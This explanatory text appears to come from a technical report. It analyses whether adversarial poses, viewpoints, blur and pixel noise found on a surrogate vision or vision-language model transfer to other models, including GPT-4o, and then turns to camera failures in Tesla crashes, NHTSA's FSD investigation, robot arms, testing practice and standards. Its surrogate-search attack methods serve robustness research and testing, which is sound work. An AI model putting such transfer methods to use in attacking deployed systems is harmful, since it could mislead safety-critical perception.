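An attacker who can't query the target model can search for a misleading pose or blur on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that the target makes the same mistake. Researchers say that an error transfers if it recurs on the target. Transfer also matters to testers, because pictures that are difficult for one model help them test other models only if the pictures are difficult for those models too.

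### Why a transfer rate needs a baseline

The usual measure is the share of the surrogate's errors that the target repeats:

transfer rate = pictures that both models get wrong / pictures that the surrogate gets wrong

Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 970 of the same 1,000 random poses. The table shows how often B is wrong if its errors are independent of A's, and if the two models tend to fail on the same poses.

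| | B wrong where A is wrong (970 poses) | B wrong where A is right (30 poses) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 941 (97%) | 29 (97%) |
| Related errors | 960 (99%) | 10 (33%) |

The transfer rate barely distinguishes the two cases, at 97% in one and 99% in the other. It could hardly be lower than 97%, because A is right on only 30 poses, so at least 940 of B's 970 errors must coincide with A's. The last column is much more informative, because if the errors are related, B does far better on the poses that A gets right.

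The rate at which model A's errors transfer to model B should therefore be compared with one of two baselines. Comparing it with B's error rate on random poses shows how much an attacker gains by searching on A first. Comparing it with B's error rate on the poses that A classifies correctly shows whether the two models fail on the same poses.

### Transfer of random poses

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 random poses that Inception v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and tested other models on them. For a typical object, AlexNet was wrong on 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 on 99.4%.

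AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses that had misled Inception v3 raised its error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The paper doesn't give ResNet-50's error rate on random poses. If it was close to Inception v3's, which was about 97%, the selection added two or three points, and an attacker would have done almost as well against either model by choosing poses at random.

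The labels are better evidence that the models share errors. ResNet-50's wrong label matched Inception v3's 27.7% of the time, and AlexNet's matched it 10.1% of the time. Alcorn's group don't report how often the labels would match by chance. That rate would be higher than the 0.1% expected if a model spread its errors evenly over the 999 wrong labels, because models favour certain labels for each object. For example, if two models each independently called a bus a "snowplow" in 40% of failing poses, they would agree on that label alone 16% of the time.

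They tested YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector trained on COCO, a different collection of photographs with 80 kinds of object. They used 13 of their objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary poses, and compared its performance on poses that had misled Inception v3 with a baseline of poses that Inception v3 had confidently labelled correctly.

| Object | YOLOv3 correct where Inception v3 was right | YOLOv3 correct where Inception v3 was wrong |
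|---|---|---|
| School bus | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Moving van | 80.0% | 1.1% |
| German shepherd | 93.3% | 30.1% |
| Umbrella | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| Jeans (counted as "person") | 96.7% | 69.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 81.0% | 24.5% |

YOLOv3 was wrong on 75.5% of the poses that Inception v3 misclassified but only 19.0% of the others. AlexNet's transfer rate was higher, at 99.9%, but YOLOv3's result is much stronger evidence that the same poses are difficult for different models.

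Searching for errors on Inception v3 would not necessarily help someone attack YOLOv3. YOLOv3's error rate on random poses would be roughly 71%, only a few points below its 75.5% on poses that Inception v3 misclassified. The 71% comes from weighting YOLOv3's two error rates for each object by how often Inception v3 was wrong and right on that object. It is an estimate, since the test included only poses on which Inception v3 was confident.

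Distance from the camera may explain much of the overlap between Inception v3's errors and YOLOv3's. Inception v3 was right mostly when the object was close, so objects probably looked larger in those pictures and were easier for YOLOv3 too. Comparing poses at the same distance would show whether the two models also fail at the same angles.

### Transfer of viewpoints

The viewpoint searches allow a smaller range of distances. Dong and colleagues ran ViewFool against ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, drew viewpoints from the distributions it found, and tested nine other classifiers on the resulting pictures. Six of the nine are convolutional networks, two (DeiT-B and Swin-B) are vision transformers, and one (Mixer-B) has a third kind of design.

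| Classifier | Wrong on viewpoints found with ResNet-50 | Wrong on viewpoints found with ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 86.52% | 82.83% |
| Inception v3 | 82.00% | 78.73% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 82.00% | 79.07% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.07% | 77.45% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.62% | 74.92% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.11% | 73.97% |
| DeiT-B | 69.35% | 69.45% |
| Swin-B | 59.62% | 59.01% |
| Mixer-B | 90.37% | 85.72% |

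ResNet-50 was wrong on 88.79% of the viewpoints found by searching for its errors, and ViT-B/16 was wrong on 82.14% of those found by searching for its own. Dong's group reports error rates on random viewpoints only for these two models, so the table doesn't show how much the search contributed to the other models' errors. Mixer-B was wrong more often than ResNet-50 on the viewpoints found with ResNet-50, which suggests that Mixer-B also fails on many random viewpoints.

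The two columns can still be compared, because a classifier's general weakness affects both equally. The error rates of two transformers, DeiT-B and Swin-B, differed by less than a point between viewpoints found with a transformer and those found with a convolutional network. If errors depended heavily on a network's design, the transformer's viewpoints should have misled them more. The six convolutional networks had error rates four points higher on average on viewpoints found with ResNet-50, so the group used ResNet-50 to choose the viewpoints for ImageNet-V.

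Broader distributions of viewpoints transferred a little better to other classifiers. Adding the entropy term, which widens the distribution, raised the average error rate of the nine other classifiers from 75.2% to 79.0% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. Dong's group think the term keeps the search from settling on viewpoints that mislead only the surrogate. When ViT-B/16 was the surrogate, the average rose by only half a percentage point and three classifiers made fewer errors, so the benefit is uncertain.

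### Transfer between vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues ran AdvDreamer on OpenCLIP and on BLIP, an earlier vision-language model. They then used the pictures from the centres of the distributions to test other models, including OpenAI's original CLIP and Google's SigLIP, a similar encoder.

| Model | Original photographs | Random poses | Found with OpenCLIP | Found with BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
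| OpenCLIP | 97.7% | 62.6% | 18.0% | 34.7% |
| BLIP | 82.7% | 56.0% | 30.7% | 17.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 84.0% | 57.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 85.3% | – | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| MetaCLIP | 91.0% | – | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| SigLIP | 95.3% | – | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| ALBEF | 65.0% | – | 27.7% | 25.7% |

With accuracy on random poses as the baseline, it is possible to calculate how much of the search's extra effect carries over to another model:

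share transferred = (random accuracy − accuracy on transferred poses) / (random accuracy − accuracy on the model's own worst poses)

Poses that the search found with OpenCLIP have 65% as much effect on BLIP as poses it found with BLIP itself, calculated as (56.0 − 30.7)/(56.0 − 17.3). For OpenCLIP on poses found with BLIP, the figure is 63%.

On the poses found with OpenCLIP, accuracy fell by 56 points for CLIP and 61 for SigLIP. The paper doesn't report how either model does on random poses, but these lowered accuracy by 25 to 35 points on the six models it did test. If the drop is in the same range for CLIP and SigLIP, at least 20 points of each fall came from the search.

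Poses drawn from the whole distribution transferred more completely but lowered scores less. BLIP scored 56.0% on random poses, 51.3% on poses from the distribution found with BLIP and 48.4% on poses from the one found with OpenCLIP. So the poses found with OpenCLIP were at least as difficult for BLIP as those found by attacking BLIP directly.

All the models received the same generated pictures, so some of this transfer may come from flaws in the pictures rather than from the poses.

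GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so the group ran the search on one of OpenAI's CLIP models instead. GPT-4o answered 75.4% of questions about the original photographs correctly and 50.3% at the centre of the distribution the search found, a fall of 25.1 points. Random poses lowered its score to 56.3%, so 19.1 of those points required no search. The remaining 6 points could partly be due to chance, since the test used only 300 photographs. GPT-4o mini fell from 68.6% to 51.7% under random poses and 42.7% after the search.

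The search had a larger effect in one of the captioning tests. On a scale of up to 30 points, GPT-4 rated GPT-4o's captions for one collection at 24.9 for the original photographs, 20.9 for random poses and 14.6 for the poses found with CLIP, so the search caused more than half of the decline. Searching on a surrogate can therefore worsen a commercial model's performance, but it contributed much less to GPT-4o's wrong answers than the fall from 75.4% to 50.3% suggests.

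### Flat rotations and camera effects

The experiments on flat photographs and camera effects give less information about whether errors transfer between models. Dong's group tested the changes that also apply to a flat photograph (tilt, shift and scale) only on ResNet-50, so those tests give no transfer rate.

Errors from motion blur transferred poorly in the simulation by Guo's team. Camera movements computed to mislead Inception v3 did so for most of the cars, but they misled three other networks for fewer than 15% of them. The missing baseline matters less here, because the transfer would be small even if random movements of the same length had caused no errors.

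Bad exposures seem to affect many models in the same way. When Baek's group photographed printed pictures, one camera setting chosen for all the models did almost as well on average as settings chosen separately for each model and picture. This would be unlikely if each model failed at different exposures.

### Comparison with pixel noise

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred ways of making pixel noise transfer between models. The table shows error rates on pictures with noise that was found by searching on ResNet-50 and limited to 16 on the 255-point scale.

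| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (the "fast" method) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| OPS, a more recent method | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Computing the noise in ten small steps instead of one makes it fool ResNet-50 almost every time but the other models less often. Wang's group attribute this to overfitting, in which the noise exploits details peculiar to the surrogate, ResNet-50. Many of the methods that transfer better, including OPS, average gradients over several altered versions of the picture, so the noise can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels, much as ViewFool's broader distributions can't depend on one exact viewpoint.

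Noise can transfer between models too, though results from the older methods suggest otherwise. OPS searched for noise on a convolutional network, and that noise misled a transformer, ViT, on 90.6% of pictures. Wang and colleagues don't subtract errors on clean pictures, but these must be rare, since ViT was wrong on only 7.5% of pictures even with the ten-step noise. Nearly all of the 90.6% is therefore due to the noise. By contrast, AlexNet was wrong on 99.9% of Alcorn's poses, but nearly all of those errors would have occurred with random poses too.

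### Shared gaps in training or peculiarities of each model

Alcorn's group offer two explanations for why errors found on one model recurred on others. Training photographs may leave out unusual poses, and models may be fragile to small changes in the poses that the photographs include. If different collections of photographs lack the same poses, models trained on them should fail on those poses. Fragility need not produce shared errors. Aliasing, for example, depends partly on each network's weights, so the exact angle at which it causes an error should often differ between networks.

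Some of the viewpoints that ViewFool found fit the first explanation because they show objects upside down or from above, which Dong and colleagues note is uncommon in ImageNet. Ruan and colleagues likewise blame gaps in the captioned pictures used to train vision-language models, but they didn't measure which poses those pictures contain.

Alcorn's group also searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures for the ones most similar to the failing poses. Some of the closest matches belonged to the category that Inception v3 had wrongly chosen. This could explain why models trained on the same photographs sometimes give the same wrong label, but the group chose its published examples because they were interesting. It also used AlexNet to measure similarity, so a match may show only that AlexNet confuses the two pictures.

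Results from newer models indirectly support this. Encoders reported in 2025 correctly labelled most of ImageNet-A, whose photographs had misled ResNet-50 almost every time. Gemini 1.5 named nearly all the rotated objects in the test by Ollikka's group. Larger and more varied training sets may have filled the gaps, but the newer models' greater size and different designs could also explain the improvement.

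Gaps in training can't fully explain these failures, because networks trained on evenly spread camera positions still failed at many positions within the same range. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned from ImageNet, yet ResNet-50 repeated Inception v3's wrong labels almost three times as often as AlexNet did. About a third of AdvDreamer's extra effect didn't transfer between OpenCLIP and BLIP. Most plausibly, models share broad regions of difficult poses, but the exact pose at which each does worst depends partly on the model.

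Some errors may recur across models simply because the picture contains too little information to identify the object, as with the "accidental" views mentioned earlier. Such pictures would mislead every model, whatever its training or design.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could prepare two collections of rendered objects, one without views from above and the other without views from behind. On each collection, they would train ordinary convolutional networks and networks designed to avoid aliasing, several of each from different random starting weights. They would then search for poses that each network misclassifies and test those poses on all the other networks.

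The right baseline would be the target's error rate on random poses of the same object at the same distance. If a target is wrong on 70% of the transferred poses and 40% of the random ones, the transferred effect is 30 percentage points. If gaps in the training pictures are the main cause, this effect should be large between networks trained on the same collection, even when their designs differ, and small between networks trained on different collections. If the design matters most, the effect should be large between networks with the same design, even when their training collections differ, and small between networks with different designs. If the errors depend on each network's particular weights, the effect should be small even between networks with the same design and training pictures.

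The researchers would also need to have people name the objects without a time limit, so that they could discard views that contain too little information. They would then need to make a new picture of each pose for the target, with a different renderer or a real camera, so that flaws in the surrogate's pictures couldn't transfer along with the pose.

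## Cars and robots that rely on cameras

In the experiments so far, a model usually names the object in one picture. A car or a robot takes many pictures a second, combines them and then steers, brakes or moves an arm. One wrong label may not change what the machine does, but a run of them can cause a crash. Most of the evidence about cars comes from crash investigations, and much of the evidence about robots from simulated tasks.

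### The 2016 crash into a white truck

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit the side of a truck that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla wrote afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. By that account, the light and the trailer's colour caused the camera system to miss the trailer.

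The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, found in 2017 that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. A system without that ability might also have missed a dark trailer under a grey sky. The car also had radar, which bright light doesn't affect, but it still didn't brake. The board also blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation.

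Tesla attributed the miss to the bright sky, but that explanation is unproven without a controlled test. Someone would have to run the same software on the same approach with a dark trailer and see whether the car braked.

### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a later Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, a driver has to supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road, because Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021.

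NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that prompted its investigation. All four happened in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and in one the car killed a pedestrian. The agency moved to a second, more detailed stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

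| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Further incidents to analyse | – | 6 |

NHTSA is examining both how the cameras perform in glare and what it calls FSD's degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view becomes too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that this system fails to detect the problem or to warn the driver appropriately. A car whose cameras work poorly in fog could still be free of this defect if it warned the driver early enough.

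In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency says the data "raise concerns", but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

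### What the crashes reveal about the vision model

NHTSA's public documents don't identify which part of the system failed, and the phrase "lost track of or never detected" fits several explanations. Glare may have saturated the sensor, or fog may have removed the contrast, so that no model could have found the vehicle in the picture. The network may have missed a vehicle that was visible, which is the kind of error the laboratory experiments study. Or the network may have found the vehicle in some frames and the tracking software dropped it.

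The recorded video could help separate the possible causes. If people can easily find the vehicle in the original frames, the fault probably lies in the software. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks for video of each crash, with and without the system's annotations, and for drawings of the car's planned path.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD uniformly, so NHTSA thinks the count may be too low. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. A rate for fog would also require the mileage in fog, and judging that rate would require a comparison with people driving in the same fog.

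Other crashes provide little evidence on this question unless investigators establish how good the visibility was and what state the system was in. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in California and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

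### How early a warning has to come

NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver. A short calculation shows why these figures matter:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 30 × 1.5 + 900/14, or about 109 metres, to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². If fog cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, a warning about a stationary car ahead comes too late. The car could stop within 60 metres only if it were travelling at about 20 m/s (73 km/h) or less. The system therefore has to react to the fog itself, before it can detect any obstacle. A driver who has stopped watching the road will need even more time, and NHTSA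 suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they had to intervene.

An oversensitive alarm causes a different problem, because drivers may learn to ignore it. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the alarm goes off in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two in three are false. Raising the alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more fog.

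NHTSA has asked for the counts of correct and false alarms, the threshold, and any trade-offs Tesla saw when it reduced false braking. It has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Whether this change contributed to any of the crashes is still unknown.

### Tesla's claimed remedies

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature. Judging by its name, the method presumably uses sensor data from before the camera's usual processing. That could recover detail that the processing would discard, but not light that a saturated sensor cell never recorded or detail hidden by thick fog.

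The agency has also asked for everything connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only design. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. In October, Digital Trends reported that the investigation was continuing and listed no resulting recall.

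Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" and better speed handling in bad weather. Choosing a better speed in fog would reduce the stopping distance, but it wouldn't warn the driver that the cameras can't see. According to the notes, version 15 also monitors the driver less strictly in the faster driving profiles, which could lengthen the reaction time in the calculation above.

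### Why one wrong frame need not cause a wrong action

If a model is wrong on 10% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong only when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of frames, and a car takes a majority vote over five frames. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time. But if the errors come from a bad viewpoint that lasts for all five frames, the frames are either all right or all wrong, and the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

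Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the sun causes the model to misclassify every frame in 8% of approaches, and in the other 92% the model is wrong on about 2.2% of frames, independently. Its error rate per frame is again 10%. The vote removes nearly all the scattered errors, but it is still wrong in about 8% of approaches.

Successive frames are rarely independent. A car at 30 m/s moves 5 metres while a camera running at 30 frames a second takes five pictures. If a sign is 60 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path, its direction changes only from 2.9 to 3.1 degrees over that distance. Glare would hardly change in that time. Errors caused by aliasing could come and go with tiny shifts, so voting across frames should help more with those errors than with glare.

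Using frames that are further apart in time makes the errors less alike but delays the decision. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres if the five frames are spread over two seconds.

### Tracking, other sensors and refusing to act

Tracking software predicts where a known object should be in the next frame. If a car is 50 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the software predicts a gap of 49 metres a tenth of a second later, so the vehicle can still plan around the car if the network misses it for a few frames. The prediction soon goes out of date. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s², it will be 3 metres closer than predicted after one second and 12 metres closer after two. Tracking also can't help with an object that the network has never detected.

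A second sensor helps most if it fails under different conditions from the camera. Radar uses radio waves, which glare and fog hardly affect. If the camera and the radar each miss 10% of obstacles independently, a car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle would miss only the 1% that both miss. It would also brake for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both report an obstacle would miss 19%. The benefit therefore depends on how the software combines the two sensors. In the study by Zhou's group, the camera-radar systems became much less accurate when only the camera was disturbed.

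A system can also avoid acting on pictures that it can't interpret reliably. A low probability for the top label can help identify these pictures, but this check misses confident errors, which Inception v3 made on many of Alcorn's poses. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a fast lane in fog may be hit from behind. The car may have to slow down instead, or hand control to a driver who is ready to take over.

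### Robot arms whose camera has moved

Moving a camera shifts every frame in the same way, so voting across frames can't remove the error. LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 test for robot control models, measures this effect. It modifies LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, by varying the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Models that succeeded about 95% of the time on the standard test could fall below 30% after modest changes. They were particularly sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position.

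In the standard test, the camera stays where it was during training, so a model can learn which place on the table matches each place in the picture. Turning the camera by 5 degrees shifts the image of an object one metre away as much as moving the object 8.7 centimetres would. A model that relied only on the object's position in the picture would close the gripper almost 9 centimetres to one side of the object. A model that used the gap between the gripper and the object in the picture would be much less affected, because both shift together. The low scores suggest that many models rely too heavily on fixed positions, although a new viewpoint could also lower scores by hiding parts of an object or changing its apparent shape.

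Small errors also add up over a task. An arm that completes each step 99% of the time and can't retry will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time. If its success rate per step falls to 88%, it will finish only about 28% of the time. A model with a low task score may therefore still succeed at most individual movements. An arm that notices a missed grasp and tries again would do better.

Training on several viewpoints helps, as G³VLA showed in simulation. Trials on physical robots are more relevant to real-world use but take much longer to run. A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. For example, nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 55% and almost 100%.

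A fixed robot can also check whether its camera has moved. Suppose a marker on the robot's base should always appear at the same place in the picture, and the focal length is 600 pixels. Turning the camera by 5 degrees moves a marker near the centre by about 52 pixels, which ordinary software can easily detect. The robot can then stop until someone moves the camera back or recalibrates it. This check requires no knowledge of the control model.

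### Testing a camera system before and after release

Take a company that wants to use a robot arm in a warehouse. It could test the arm as follows:

1. It states the conditions in which the arm may work. These could include camera angles within 5 degrees of the intended one, a range of heights and light levels, and the permitted exposure settings. It also says what the arm must do outside them.
2. It draws random conditions from that range, weighted by how often they occur in the warehouse, and measures how often the arm fails. If 300 independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.
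3. It searches the same range for the worst cases. Five camera angles, three heights, four light levels and three exposures make 180 combinations, which a simulator can test for every task.
4. It repeats a random sample and the worst cases with the real camera, arm and lighting. Baek's group found that digital imitations of camera effects were a poor substitute for real photographs.
5. After release, it records the camera's position, the exposure and the alarms, and stops the arm or calls for help when the conditions leave the tested range.

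The search can find a bad angle that occurs once in a thousand, which the random trials may miss. The company then has to fix the failure or exclude that angle from the permitted range, unless the failure is both rare and harmless. For some simple transformations, certificates can complement the search. A company that expects deliberate interference with the camera needs separate tests for it.

The monitor in the last step needs its own tests. For a car, that means recording fog, glare and dust at several levels of severity, counting missed and false alarms at each level, and testing whether drivers notice the alert and take over in time. NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence on all these points, including the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the data used to train and test its detection software.

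A software update can improve a network on average but make it worse at one angle or in one kind of light. Before releasing an update, the company should therefore rerun the old worst cases and search for new ones.

### Standards and law

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is an international standard for road vehicles. It covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, such as when a camera system misses a car in glare even though no part is broken. Manufacturers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test both for known dangerous situations and for ones they haven't thought of. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but not deliberate attacks.

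ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the choice of training and test data, the evidence that the system is safe enough, and monitoring after release. Both documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. They don't apply to warehouse robots, but a robot maker could borrow their methods.

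Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and to inconsistencies in its surroundings, for example with a backup system. Where appropriate, the provider must protect the system against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify which angles or light levels to test.

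An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under the act as passed in 2024, a robot in the second group counts as high-risk if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

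Article 15 doesn't apply directly to ordinary cars, because the act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. But the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, and Digital Trends expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest.

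In the United States, manufacturers don't need NHTSA's approval before they release a system like FSD. The agency investigates after problems appear, and a defect can lead to a recall. China's first mandatory standard for more automated cars, which drive themselves in some conditions without constant supervision, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It includes tests by outside organisations.
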